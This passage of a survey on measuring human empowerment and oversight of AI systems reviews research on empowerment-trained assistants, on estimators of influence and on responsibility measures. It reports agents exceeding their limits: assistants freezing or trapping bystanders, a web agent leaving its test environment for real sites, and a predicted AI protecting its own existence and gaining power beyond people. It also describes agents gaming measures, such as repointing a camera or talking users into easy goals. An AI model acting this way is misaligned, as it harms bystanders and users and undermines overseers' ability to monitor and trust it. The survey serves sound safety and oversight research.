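*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied the idea to language models that suggest code. The assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice. For training examples, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation was. They kept the longest stretch with a likelihood above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold they chose, and trained the assistant to suggest that stretch.

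The method estimates only an upper limit on effective empowerment, the entropy of the text, from a single sample. It then hands low-entropy text to the assistant, on the theory that writing it gives the programmer little influence. This is very different from calculating channel capacity, and it does not measure what the programmer could bring about.

The threshold η also varied. In simulations it was 0.32, so a suggestion had to be at least 80% likely. In the study with real people it was 4, which allowed suggestions that were only about 6% likely. Even routine code can be that hard to predict word for word, but some of these suggestions may have contained real decisions.

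In the simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. When Gemma-3-27B played that role, it solved 17% to 18% of the problems with help from three assistant models trained this way, and 7% to 10% with the best alternative version of each assistant.

In the human study, 18 programmers spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They did not know which was which, and 78% preferred the trained assistant (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. But the trained assistant made only 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. The average participant therefore accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained model. Participants seem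 to have benefited from fewer bad interruptions rather than more help. The paper does not report whether they solved more problems with the trained assistant.

Preference is also weak evidence of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with greater potential to disempower them. Participants' edits to the code are more informative. On average, participants later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion from the trained assistant and 12.9 from the other assistant.

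The method still has trouble with code that is predictable in general but not for a particular person. If nine in ten programmers would round a price to the nearest penny, the method treats rounding as routine, and the tenth has to notice the decision and reverse it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Each assistant so far served the only person in its environment. Yang and colleagues added a bystander in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, each a 5-by-5 grid. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they arrive. Boxes hem in the user at the start, while the bystander has an open route.

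They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability, and trained each assistant on one of two objectives. One was to maximise the user's effective empowerment. The other, goal inference, was to work out the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective took the bystander into account. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant acting at random.

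| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants, but it made a large difference for the two stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment has less reason to freeze anyone, because its calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. They also suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help without getting in the bystander's way. They did not test these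 explanations separately.

The assistants caused harm in several ways. One that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. A third caused harm by not helping, leaving a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The percentages count every layout in which the bystander did worse than with the random assistant, however small the loss, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or hurt the bystander would score about 50%. Most of the results are close to that. Only goal inference with freezing is far above it. The two stronger empowerment-maximising assistants are well below it, so bystanders usually did no worse with them than with the random assistant. In the last row, though, the random assistant is an easy baseline to beat, because it can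 freeze people and presumably sometimes does.

The estimate of empowerment was also crude. It was based on where the person ended up after each possible first move, if everyone moved at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. The assistant moved at random too, so the estimate reflected where it had put the boxes, but not how it would respond to the bystander's next move. The people in the experiment itself were simulated, and they followed planned paths to their goals without adapting to the assistant. A real bystander might object to the assistant or learn to avoid it.

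Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in 110 other layouts. In the 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight but see no obvious way to choose the weights. An assistant in a busy office would also need to know what every bystander could do.

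### Menus, promises and norms

Heitzig and Potham predict how an AI would behave if it maximised individual power. Their predictions come from analysing simple models and, in some cases, from informal argument, so they are less certain than experimental results.

An AI built to maximise human empowerment would limit the size of menus. If a person is 21 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, the limit would be about 20 options. The AI could still offer more options overall by splitting them across successive menus. For example, it could arrange 1,000 options as three successive menus of ten. If the person were equally accurate with each menu, they would reach the right option 34% of the time, compared with 2% for a single menu. With an exponent of 2, and ignoring the delay from using several menus, their individual power would be 6.9 bits instead of −1.2.

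The AI would also make binding commitments, because people plan better when they know how it will react. Suppose someone has four possible goals and can attain any of them alone with 80% probability. The AI would always succeed if asked, but the person sees only a 70% chance that it will obey, so they work alone. Their individual power is log₂ (4 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.36 bits. If the AI credibly promises to obey, they ask for help and their power rises to 2 bits. Their empowerment doesn't change, because the AI would have responded in the same way without the promise.

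Heitzig and Potham expect respect for social norms for a similar reason. If people on a staircase expect everyone to keep right, a robot that walks on the left makes it harder for them to get where they are going. This argument covers only norms that help people attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to divide resources equally in most cases, and to withhold dangerous tools unless it thinks people are very unlikely to do harm with them.

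Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI that does research for people might make discoveries only it can understand, and so gain more power than it gives them. They also expect the AI to protect its own existence. They consider it debatable whether such power-seeking is a problem when human power rises as well. But the objective contains only human power, so nothing in it would limit how far the AI's power could exceed people's.

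### Why a good measure can be a bad target

A measure of human control can be accurate in almost every case and still fail when an AI maximises it. Suppose a measure correctly scores 999 in every 1,000 ways an assistant could behave, but scores the other one far too high. It will rarely mislead someone who uses it to check an ordinary assistant. But an AI that searches 10,000 ways of behaving for the highest score will almost certainly find one of the errors and choose it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

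The errors can be in the measure, as with the board of switches, or in how the AI applies it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit that ability. For example, if it judged a person's influence through a camera, it could raise its estimate by pointing the camera at whatever that person affected most.

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so they recommend maximising it only "softly". The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and β sets how strongly the AI maximises. With β at 5, an action that scores 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely. This leaves some room for small errors, but an error that adds 10 bits to an action's score makes that action about 10¹⁵ times as likely relative to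 the others, so soft maximisation gives little protection against the largest errors.

Even a perfect measure of options would be a questionable target, because people want to use their options as well as have them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple deciding to have a child. They will have far fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them.

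Individual power does not fully avoid this problem. Blocking a goal lowers the score, since the person can no longer attain it, but the reduction can be small. Suppose someone can attain 16 goals, one of which would permanently leave them with only four. Blocking that goal reduces their power at each step by 0.09 bits, while pursuing it would reduce their power at each later step by 2 bits. An AI maximising the sum of their individual power over time, with a discount factor of 0.99, would block the goal if it estimated more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance per step that they would choose it.

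Heitzig and Potham mention that human power could instead be used as a constraint. The AI would pursue some other objective but could not let human power fall below its starting level. This would give it less reason to seek out extreme cases where the measure is unreliable. But the constraint could be impossible to satisfy, and it would stop the AI from helping the couple. Exempting losses that people choose for themselves would solve the second problem, but only if the AI could tell a free choice from one it had talked them into.

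## Can these quantities be measured in practice?

To use any of these measures as a check, a reward or a constraint, we need its numerical value. In the small examples so far, we could calculate it by hand because we knew how the assistant would respond to every request. For a real AI agent, developers have to estimate it from limited data, and some errors in the estimate are much more dangerous than others.

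### Why exact calculation stops at small worlds

To compute channel capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome after every possible action. Listing these probabilities is feasible for the four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which has 81 configurations, but an assistant that accepts 20-word requests from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible requests. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues call channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute".

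Effective empowerment and transfer entropy don't require a search for the best behaviour, so one could estimate them from a log by counting how often each request led to each outcome. But counting overestimates influence when data are scarce, because coincidences add to the estimate. Suppose an assistant ignores requests and delivers one of four outcomes at random. After 50 requests, the user's estimated influence would average about 0.14 bits, even though the user has none.

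Free text makes this problem much worse. If a log contains 1,024 requests and 1,024 replies, all worded differently, every request appears with exactly one reply. Estimating mutual information from these counts then gives 10 bits, even if the assistant read none of the requests.

### Estimating influence from below

A common alternative is to train a decoder, a model that looks at the outcome and guesses the request. If q(x | y) is the probability the decoder gives to the true request x after seeing outcome y, then

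I(X; Y) ≥ H(X) + the average of log₂ q(x | y).

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right, and any mistake lowers the right side. For the assistant that delivers the requested outcome 90% of the time, with all four requests equally likely, a perfect decoder gives the true value of 1.37 bits. A decoder that always puts 70% on the delivered outcome and 10% on each of the others gives 1.20 bits. The guarantee requires testing the decoder on new data, since a decoder that has memorised its training log can score too high.

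Contrastive estimators replace the guess with a multiple-choice test. A model sees a request and K outcomes, one of which really followed the request, while the others come from elsewhere in the log. It gives each outcome a positive score, and the estimate is the average of

log₂ (score of the true outcome / average score of all K outcomes).

A contrastive estimator divides the true outcome's positive score by the average score of K outcomes, including the true one. This ratio can't exceed K, so the estimate of mutual information, which is the average logarithm of the ratio, can't exceed log₂ K bits. With 64 outcomes, the estimate is at most 6 bits, however much influence the person has. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) compared several estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. When the true value was far above the limit, the contrastive estimate was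 stable but far too low. An alternative without this bias varied widely from one sample to the next.

Better algorithms can't fully remove this problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proved that any lower bound that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of bits it certifies. Certifying 20 bits takes about a million samples, and 30 bits about a billion, according to the version of this result in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019). This matters less for measures based on a short list of goals, because they involve few bits. With four goals, for example, goal revelation is at most 2 bits.

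### Which errors are dangerous

If the estimate is meant to show that a person still has influence over an agent, overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating, because false reassurance is usually more harmful than a false alarm. Lower bounds are therefore a good choice for this purpose, unlike simple counting, which tends to overestimate.

A lower bound can't show that an AI's own power, or its influence over the person, is small. If the lower bound on an assistant's influence over its user is 0.1 bits, the true value could still be 5 bits. Ruling that out would require an upper bound, and the one tested in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* had large bias and variance when the batch of samples was too small.

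Even a valid lower bound can hide a loss of control. Suppose an AI reduces a person's influence from 10 bits to 7. A contrastive estimate capped at 6 bits would be about 6 before and after, so a developer would see no change.

Estimators that subtract one number from another can be too high or too low. Massari and colleagues trained two models to predict what an agent would see next, only one of which was given the agent's action, and used the difference between their errors as a stand-in for empowerment. If the model without the action is poorly trained, the difference is too large and overstates how much the action matters.

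### The empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated effective empowerment from the text that agents read and write. Their method, EELMA, works as follows:

1. From a log of the agent's behaviour, take an observation, the action that followed, and another observation a random number of steps later.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers with a language model, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" come out nearly the same.
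3. Score how well the later observation fits, with and without the action, and average the difference, much as for the reward of the Overcooked assistant.

EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the true values in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, where the true values can be calculated. With paraphrased observations, estimates made by counting were typically off by 0.30 bits in the gridworld and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

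Song and colleagues propose empowerment as a measure of general ability that needs no list of tasks. They tested it on four kinds of website in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. On three of them, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relation, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page.

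Two other exceptions show that the number measures how much a model's actions affect what it sees next, even when the model fails its task. In a customer-service test where all the models failed almost every task, the smallest models scored highest because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. On the Reddit tasks, a model called Qwen scored high partly because it left the test environment and visited real websites in 40% of its attempts. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion, which it is for a measure of ability, but such a high score would be a useful warning to someone monitoring whether agents stay within their limits.

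They also tested the method for monitoring. An agent running on GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to a shop's administration panel. It succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated effective empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True effective empowerment is never negative, so the second estimate is off by at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the size of the first. The method still separated the two groups clearly (p < 0.001), but a difference of a tenth of a bit could be estimation error.

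All of these numbers measure the agent's power, not the human's. An agent that gains administrator access has more influence whether it obeys its user or locks them out. One could apply the same method to a person by replacing the agent's actions with the person's messages, but the result would have the weaknesses of effective empowerment. For example, someone who always makes the same request would score zero.

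### Testing for transfer entropy

Estimates of transfer entropy from limited data are usually positive even when there is no influence, so researchers check them with a permutation test. They shuffle the order of the source series, for example a person's requests, and recalculate the transfer entropy. Shuffling destroys any real link, so repeating it a few hundred times shows which values arise by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as high as the original, researchers call the result significant. With this threshold, the test should give a false positive in about 5% of cases where there is no influence.

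In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) found that this test fails badly when agents are still learning. They trained simple software agents in two games, a social dilemma and a coordination game, for 12,000 rounds each. They then paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. The test still found significant influence in 100.00% of 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination game.

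The cause is a trend in both series. As is common in training, the agents acted randomly at first and then less and less so. Both agents' moves therefore changed over training, so one agent's move gave some information about how far training had progressed, which helped to predict the other's move. Shuffling the whole series removes this information, so the original looks significant by comparison. The problem remained when each agent had its own schedule for reducing randomness, and when one series was shifted in time instead of shuffled.

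Ignoring small values would not solve the problem either, because a threshold high enough to remove all the false positives in a sample of 400 pairs would also have removed 21.7% of the real links. Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three better remedies. The table shows how often each still indicated influence where there was none.

| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners per run | Coordination game, four learners per run |
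|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the first 8,000 rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Shuffling within blocks works because the trend barely changes inside a block of 375 rounds, so the shuffled series keeps it. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend this method, which was also better at finding real influence. When they added artificial links of a certain strength to the social dilemma, it detected 82.5% of them, compared with 58.0% for the version that also conditions on the block. But it can miss influence that works slowly. It detected 43.2% of links in a test of such influence, compared with 57.5% for discarding the early rounds. No remedy brought the error rate down to 5% in the social dilemma with four learners.

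Papadopoulos and Psannis reproduced this failure with random sequences that had a trend but involved no agents or learning. It could also occur with people. For example, a new user might give an assistant fewer instructions as they get used to it, while software updates make the assistant ask for confirmation less often. A standard permutation test could then indicate that the user influences the assistant, even if the assistant ignores every instruction. Overstating the user's influence in this way is more dangerous than understating it.

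### A floor from success rates

For deployed systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that events carry about a person's goal. This bound, the satisfaction floor, requires only two averages from a log of interactions. P is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and K is the average number of the N listed goals that an outcome satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them.

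To derive it, imagine shuffling the goals in the log, so that each outcome is paired with a random person's goal. Goal revelation measures how far the real pairs differ from these shuffled ones. Now reduce each pair to a single yes-or-no fact, whether the outcome satisfies the goal. In the real log the answer is yes with probability P. In the shuffled log it is yes with probability c = K/N, if all goals are equally likely. Throwing away detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so

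goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P / c) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − c)].

With four goals, 90% success and one goal satisfied per outcome, c is 0.25 and the floor is 1.66 − 0.29 ≈ 1.37 bits. If each outcome satisfied two goals on average, c would be 0.5 and the same success rate would give a floor of only 0.53 bits.

Estimating the lower bound takes far less data than estimating mutual information in general. If every outcome satisfies exactly one goal, 1,000 interactions with a 90% success rate are enough to place the bound between about 1.28 and 1.47 bits, with 95% confidence.

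The formula gives a positive result for any departure from chance, including results worse than chance. If an assistant satisfied every goal except the one its user had, P would be 0 and c would be 0.75, giving the maximum of 2 bits. The floor is therefore a sign of control only if P is higher than c.

Labelling the log is harder. Someone has to record which goal each person was pursuing and which of the listed goals each outcome satisfied. Software can often label the outcomes automatically, but a person's goal is not always visible, and recording their request in its place can give a badly wrong result. With the persuading assistant, everyone requests outcome 1 and gets it, so the formula would give 2 bits. If the log contained the goals people had before the conversation, P would equal c and the floor would be zero.

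The assumption that all goals are equally likely can also fail. Suppose the narrowing assistant, which can't deliver outcomes 3 and 4, has only users who want outcomes 1 and 2. They always succeed, so the formula gives 2 bits, although goal revelation is only 1 bit. Giving each goal equal weight would correct this, but that isn't possible here because the log contains no users with goal 3 or 4.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the floor as "a monitor rather than a training signal", because rewarding a system for how it scores on a measurement corrupts the measurement. For instance, an assistant trained to raise the floor could learn to talk people into recording goals that are easy to meet.

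### How much of a decision is the human's?

Many automated decisions have no list of goals, only a system that recommends and a person who approves. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring the human's share of such decisions as

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the outcome and Y is everything the automated system observed, calculated and recommended. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a system recommends blocking half of all payments, and a reviewer with the final say overrules it one time in ten, whether it recommends blocking or allowing the payment. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits out of 1, so her responsibility is 47%. If she always followed the advice, her responsibility would be zero.

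Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that identifies targets but lets a human operator decide whether to engage them. They found that the human's share is often low even when the human has a major role, and concluded that a policy of keeping humans "in the loop" can be misleading.

A low score is a useful warning that a reviewer may be adding nothing, but a high score doesn't show good oversight. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every payment would score 100% responsibility. One who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would score zero, and so would a careful reviewer who checked every case and agreed each time. The measure also assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time, but people who are learning to use a new system often don't.

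In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the measure with how people behave and feel. Sixty students sorted long rectangles from short ones, as if checking products for defects, with advice from a red or green light. On their own, students in one group could judge about 69% of items correctly, and those in the other about 87%. Each student used both a weak system that was right 69% of the time and a good one that was right 87%. The table compares the responsibility predicted for someone who makes the best use of the advice with the average responsibility calculated from the students' choices.

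| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students relied too little on the good system, and their responsibility was nearly four times the predicted level. They would have made better decisions by following the light, so their greater share in the decisions made the results worse.

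A second experiment with 30 students found almost the same gap, with measured responsibility at 43% and predicted responsibility at 12%. It also tested a system that distinguished between cases equally well but was set to raise far more false alarms. With that system, the students relied mostly on their own judgement, and their measured responsibility was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98, so the model ranked the conditions well. But even with a correlation this high, errors can be as large as the 34 percentage points in the table.

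The students also rated how much they had contributed, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with measured responsibility across the six conditions. However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Asking people how responsible they feel is much easier than estimating entropies, but a system that seems better than it is could make them feel less responsible than they are.
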